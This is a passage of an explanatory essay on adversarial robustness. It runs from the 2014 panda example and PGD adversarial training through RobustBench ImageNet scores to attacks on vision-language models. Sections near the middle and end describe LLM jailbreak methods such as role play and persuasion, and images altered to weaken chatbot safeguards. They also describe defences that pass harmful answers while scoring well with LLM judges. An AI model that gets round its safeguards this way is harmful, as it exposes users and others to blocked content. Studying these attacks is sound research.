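The remaining argument is that a model which fails the easy test has little hope of passing a harder one. This follows logically whenever the harder test also allows tiny changes. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe resistance to small changes as a necessary but not sufficient condition for robustness. Gilmer and colleagues showed why it is not sufficient by attacking the best-defended network for handwritten digits, which resisted changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. They altered only the background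 around each digit, by as much as they liked, and the attack always succeeded. Drawing random lines across the images, which required no access to the network's internal values, produced an error after a median of six tries.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives a reason for the research that does not depend on there being real attackers. A network may beat people on ordinary images and still do worse than the most uninformed person when someone perturbs those images, so robustness measures a kind of progress that accuracy on ordinary images does not. I think this is the best defence of the panda image as a scientific result, though it doesn't answer most of the criticism of the image as a security warning.

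### Harder to define and harder to score

Rando and colleagues think the field has since moved to problems where progress is even harder to see. Much of its research is now on large language models, particularly jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce content its safeguards should block. The panda attack succeeds if no pixel value changes by more than epsilon and the model gives the wrong label, and anyone can check both conditions. Jailbreaks have no agreed limit on the input, because a model should not give out dangerous instructions however someone asks. There is also no formal definition of what makes an output harmful.

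Gradients are also less useful for attacking language models. A pixel value can change slightly in either direction, but text consists of separate words or pieces of words, with nothing in between. According to Rando and colleagues, people who write attacks by hand, using role play, long conversations and persuasion, still outperform automatic methods.

Rando and colleagues partly accept the argument that the field is now working on real security instead of toy problems, as Gilmer and colleagues had asked. They see value in showing that an attack works when the possible harm is clear and immediate, even if nobody can measure it exactly. For scientific understanding, though, they want narrow problems with exact rules, like the one behind the panda, and they note that even that one remains unsolved after a decade of work.

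They also criticise how failure rates are measured. Researchers commonly count successful jailbreaks by asking another language model to judge whether each answer is harmful. Many of these judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if it is harmless. A defence that filters answers in much the same way as the judge can score almost perfectly and still let through all the harmful answers that the judge misses.

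## Would the same change still fool the image systems of 2026?

The altered panda image from 2014 would probably not fool most current systems. If "the same change" instead means a new perturbation calculated for a current network with the same single-step method, there is less evidence, because current benchmarks mostly use stronger attacks. Those stronger attacks still fool ordinarily trained networks almost every time, but networks trained to resist them now keep most of their accuracy.

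### The original image

Neither the main public benchmark nor the 2026 studies of robust classifiers used the altered panda, so any answer has to rely on related results.

A fair test would need the numbers that went into GoogLeNet, because the published copy may no longer contain the perturbation.

Even with those numbers, the image could fool a current model only through transfer, because Goodfellow and colleagues calculated the change for GoogLeNet. In the 2016 experiments by Kurakin and colleagues, FGSM images with changes of 16 levels out of 255 roughly doubled the error of closely related networks. The change to the panda was only about 0.9 of a level, and most classifiers of 2026 have little in common with GoogLeNet, so most would probably still label the image "panda".

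### A new single step

Anyone who can read a network's internal values can repeat the 2014 recipe on it, and the recipe would often work on an ordinarily trained network. A single step of 2 levels made Inception v3 mislabel more than half of its test photographs, and ordinary training since then has not aimed to remove the weakness. Inception v3 dates from the mid-2010s, however, so its error rate is only a rough guide to those of newer networks.

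Adversarial training, the defence proposed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaces the usual cost with an average of two costs, one for the clean image and one for its FGSM version:

½ *J*(*θ*, *x*, *y*) + ½ *J*(*θ*, *x* + *ε* sign(∇ₓ *J*(*θ*, *x*, *y*)), *y*).

The 2014 team used this method to lower a maxout network's error on FGSM digits from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. The hardened network's error was only slightly higher, at 19.6 percent, on digits altered to fool an ordinary network. The ordinary network misclassified 40.9 percent of the digits altered to fool the hardened one.

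All these tests used the same one-step attack as the training. When Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 in a similar way, it became much more robust to one-step attacks but hardly more robust to attacks with many steps. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025), a comparison of defences, warns that a network trained on examples from one attack can overfit to that attack.

### One step, repeated

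The usual many-step attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats FGSM under a cap:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = clip(*x*ₜ + *α* sign(∇ₓ *J*(*θ*, *x*ₜ, *y*))).

Here *x*ₜ is the image after *t* steps and *α* is the length of each step. The clip operation keeps each number within epsilon of its value in the clean photograph and within the range allowed for a pixel. *Auto-ART* (2026), a system for automated robustness testing, sets epsilon to 8 levels and takes 100 steps of 2 levels each. A number reaches that limit after four steps in the same direction. The remaining steps can only revise the pattern, which helps because the gradient changes as the image changes.

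Adversarial training can use PGD as well. For each training image, the program searches for the most damaging perturbation within the cap, then adjusts the network to reduce the cost of that altered image:

min over *θ* of Σ max over *η* of *J*(*θ*, *x* + *η*, *y*).

The search takes a lot of computation because each step needs another pass forwards and backwards through the network. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that building a robust network takes 3 to 30 times as long as building an ordinary one.

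Training against multi-step attacks held up much better than most alternatives. RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests published defences with standardised attacks. A copy from about the end of 2020 lists results for CIFAR-10 with pixel changes of up to 8 levels. A network trained with PGD and presented at ICLR in 2018 still classified 44.04 percent of images correctly under attack, and the best entry, from October 2020, classified 65.87 percent correctly. A defence from ICLR 2020 classified 93.79 percent of clean images correctly but only 0.26 percent under attack. One from another major conference in 2019 scored 0.28 percent under attack, and one from June 2020 scored zero.

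### Why a benchmark needs several attacks

The standard test on RobustBench is AutoAttack, which combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD, a third searches for the nearest boundary between labels, and the fourth, called Square, makes random changes and uses only the network's outputs. An image counts towards "robust accuracy" only if the network labels it correctly after each of the four attacks.

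Results for face classifiers in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) show that testing a network with only one attack can make it look more robust than it is. An undefended network recognised 95.8 percent of clean faces but none under AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, at an epsilon of .031, or about 8 levels out of 255. Square, one of the four, reduced accuracy to 0.2 percent on its own without using a gradient. A second network, trained with a method meant to protect the privacy of its training data, still recognised 88.8 percent of faces under Square, but only 0.9 percent under a PGD attack and none under all four attacks together.

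RobustBench also excludes networks that add randomness to their calculations, have gradients that are generally zero, or run an optimisation routine before producing an output. These features often make gradients harder for an attacker to use without making the network much more robust.

### The scores on ImageNet

For ImageNet, the usual limit is 4 levels, or 4/255 of the pixel range. This is more than four times the panda's change, and Redgrave and Czajka's participants could spot most changes of that size. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, publish a table of networks that anyone can download and test. These were the most robust entries from each year in a copy from May 2026, with an ordinary network for comparison:

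| Year | Network | Clean images correct | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| 2019 | ResNet-50 | 62.56% | 29.22% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-50-2 | 68.46% | 38.14% |
| 2022 | XCiT-L12 | 73.76% | 47.60% |
| 2023 | Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| 2024 | Swin-L, modified | 78.80% | 58.92% |

Under stronger attacks, the ordinary ResNet-50 classified none of the altered photographs correctly, compared with about three quarters of the clean ones. ResNet-50 is an old design, but Redgrave and Czajka's results suggest that a much smaller change would have been enough.

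The top entry in the table comes from *MIMIR* (2023), which first trains a network to reconstruct hidden parts of images and then trains it adversarially. AutoAttack lowered this network's accuracy by about 19 percentage points, turning roughly a quarter of its correct answers into wrong ones.

After a change like the panda's, the network should still classify between about 60 and 79 percent of photographs correctly. The lower figure is its score under AutoAttack, which is stronger than a single FGSM step and could change each pixel by up to 4 levels, compared with 0.9 for the panda. The upper figure is its accuracy on unaltered photographs. If the network recognised the original photograph of a panda, the 2014 method would probably fail to fool it.

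Robust accuracy can still fall when someone finds a better attack. The modified Swin-L from 2024 scores 58.92 percent in this table but 62.12 percent in Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (July 2026). Networks made with the same modification also score 2 to 3 points lower in the table for the two CIFAR collections than in *VanillaBench*. The table records the lowest known score for each network, so a later, more specialised attack probably explains the difference.

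The choice of test images also affects the score. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports 62.3 percent on 1,000 photographs for the Swin-L that is second in the table, where it scored 59.56 percent on 5,000. In the same paper, the network scored 63.9 percent under a 100-step PGD attack. The full AutoAttack lowered that by only 1.6 points, a good sign that the network's robustness does not depend on a weak test.

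### A larger network and a thousand times more data

Wang and colleagues reported the highest ImageNet score at this limit in January 2024, but it is missing from the table. Their network scored 71.0 percent under AutoAttack, compared with 59.6 percent for the previous best they listed. It scored 83.9 percent on clean images, so the attacks overturned about 15 percent of its correct answers, compared with about 24 percent for the top entry on RobustBench.

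They did this mostly by scaling up. Their network has about a billion internal values, five times as many as the largest earlier ones, and they trained it on ImageNet and more than a billion captioned pictures from the web. Because captions don't come from a fixed list of labels, they used an existing text model to turn each caption into numbers that the image network had to match.

To reduce the computing needed, they trained first on small images with two attack steps per image, then for a shorter period on full-size images with three. Training still took about 15 times as much computing as the previous best network. They estimated that the same amount of training with full-size images and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 20 times more than that.

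One of their smaller experiments shows that one-step training does not always collapse the way it did in 2016. A network trained with a single step in both periods still got 50.6 percent of images right under a 20-step attack. Using three steps in the second period raised that only to 52.5 percent and lowered clean accuracy from 75.0 to 73.0 percent. However, this experiment differs from the 2016 one in network, epsilon and many other details.

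The large network also did better against changes it had not trained on. When the limit applied to the overall length of the perturbation instead of its largest single change, the network got 70.4 percent of images right, up from a previous best of 56.2. When the limit applied to the sum of all the changes, it got 46.7 percent right, up from 33.8. The errors in that last test include any images it would have misclassified even without the changes.

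### The price in ordinary accuracy

A robust network usually makes more mistakes on clean images than an ordinary one. Bunzel compared 30 robust ImageNet networks from RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same design. On average, the robust ones were 8.52 percentage points less accurate on clean images, with differences ranging from 20.51 points worse to 0.39 points better.

Robust networks compare less favourably with the best ordinary classifier, which dates from 2022 and reached 91.0 percent. The ten most robust networks averaged 77.94 percent. The loss of accuracy has shrunk over time, since the average clean accuracy of robust networks rose from 62.56 percent in 2019 to 77.35 percent in 2024. Wang and colleagues' network, which was not among the 30, is about 7 points below the best ordinary classifier and slightly above the middle of Bunzel's list of ordinary classifiers, which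 is 82.6 percent.

Bunzel attributes the gap between networks of the same design to adversarial training. That is probably right for most of the gap, but he took many of the ordinary networks' scores from published papers, whose training methods and image preparation differ from those used for the robust networks. Nobody has yet retrained all the pairs under the same conditions.

Adversarial training probably lowers accuracy on clean images because it makes a network give up faint patterns that help on those images but that an attacker can easily reverse. The companion experiment by Ilyas and colleagues fits this account. Bunzel cites theoretical results that this trade-off is unavoidable in some settings, as well as researchers who hope to remove it with better training.

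### Robust networks still disagree with people

A network that resists small changes can still classify pictures differently from people. Reznik and colleagues took four robust ImageNet networks and searched for images that two of them would label differently. An evolutionary search adjusted the input to an image generator until one network assigned high confidence to one label and a second network to another, such as "lion" and "race car". They made 1,008 such images and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels.

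On the images made so that two networks would disagree, each network matched people's choices 48.6 to 51.3 percent of the time. This is largely a result of the design. The two networks give opposite answers on every image, so a person who agrees with one disagrees with the other, and the average has to be close to 50 percent. The more informative results are that no network was clearly closer to people than the others, and that people agreed well with each other. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85.0 to 86.8 percent of the time.

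A fairer test used 17 other robust networks that had played no part in making the images, so the images were not designed to fool them in particular. On average, these networks agreed with individual participants 67.3 percent of the time, which is better than chance but well below the 81.3 percent agreement among participants.

### Systems that answer in words

Many people now use image recognition through chatbots that accept pictures. These chatbots run on vision-language models, in which a vision encoder turns the picture into numbers that the language model can use together with the user's question. The encoder takes pixel values as input, so an attacker with access to its weights can calculate a gradient as with GoogLeNet.

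*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) introduces an attack that uses only the encoder. The attacker does not have to calculate a gradient through the whole system, so the attack needs less computation. Keeping the language model secret would therefore offer little protection if the encoder were public. The paper leaves for future work whether its altered images also fool vision-language models of a different design.

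The internal values of the best-known chatbots are secret, so an attacker would have to reuse a change made to fool another model or send many queries. The company may also resize or filter a picture before the model receives it. Success against an open model is therefore weak evidence about a closed one, and it is uncertain how often a change as small as the panda's would alter a leading chatbot's answer.

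A successful attack is also harder to define for a chatbot than for GoogLeNet, which chose one label from a fixed list. A chatbot's answer depends on the question. Given an altered panda image, it might name the wrong animal when asked for a single word but correctly describe black and white fur when asked for details. A chatbot's failure rate therefore means little without the questions and the rule for marking the answers.

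Researchers have begun to apply the older defences to vision language models. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) uses a form of adversarial training, and *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) tries to resolve the same conflict between robustness and accuracy that Bunzel measured in classifiers.

The possible harm is also different, because a chatbot follows instructions and has safeguards that an attacker may want to disable. According to Communications of the ACM, researchers have reused the panda photograph to test whether an altered image can weaken those safeguards. Alex Robey, a Carnegie Mellon University researcher interviewed by the magazine, has studied attacks on language models that control robots and self-driving cars. He found these combined systems much more vulnerable than the model alone, especially when they take both images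 and text.

### Has progress flattened?

In the same article, from October 2025, Robey said that progress against adversarial images had flattened, with no significant breakthroughs in five years. The ImageNet scores do not support this if progress means robust accuracy. The best score on RobustBench rose from 38.14 percent in 2020 to 59.68 percent in 2023, and Wang and colleagues added more than 11 points a month later.

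His view fits the period since then much better. The second-placed network on RobustBench dates from February 2023, and the leader beats it by 0.12 percentage points, or six photographs out of 5,000. Bunzel noted in July 2026 that the newest network on the benchmark was from 2024. The leaderboard may have changed little partly because researchers now work on other problems and submit fewer networks to it.

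The networks with the best scores still learn from images altered by projected gradient descent (PGD), as the 2018 network did, but they are larger and use more data and better training schedules. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by about 22 percentage points between 2018 and the end of 2020, but by only about 8 points from then until 2024, when it reached 73.71 percent.

In the usual form of adversarial training, a network's resistance to attack often rises at first and then declines as training continues. Robey's team recently developed a version that avoids the decline, but the resistance it produces is only comparable to that of the older method. He expects adversarial training to be harder for generative models, because they are larger and more complex and the training often needs hardware that only certain companies have.
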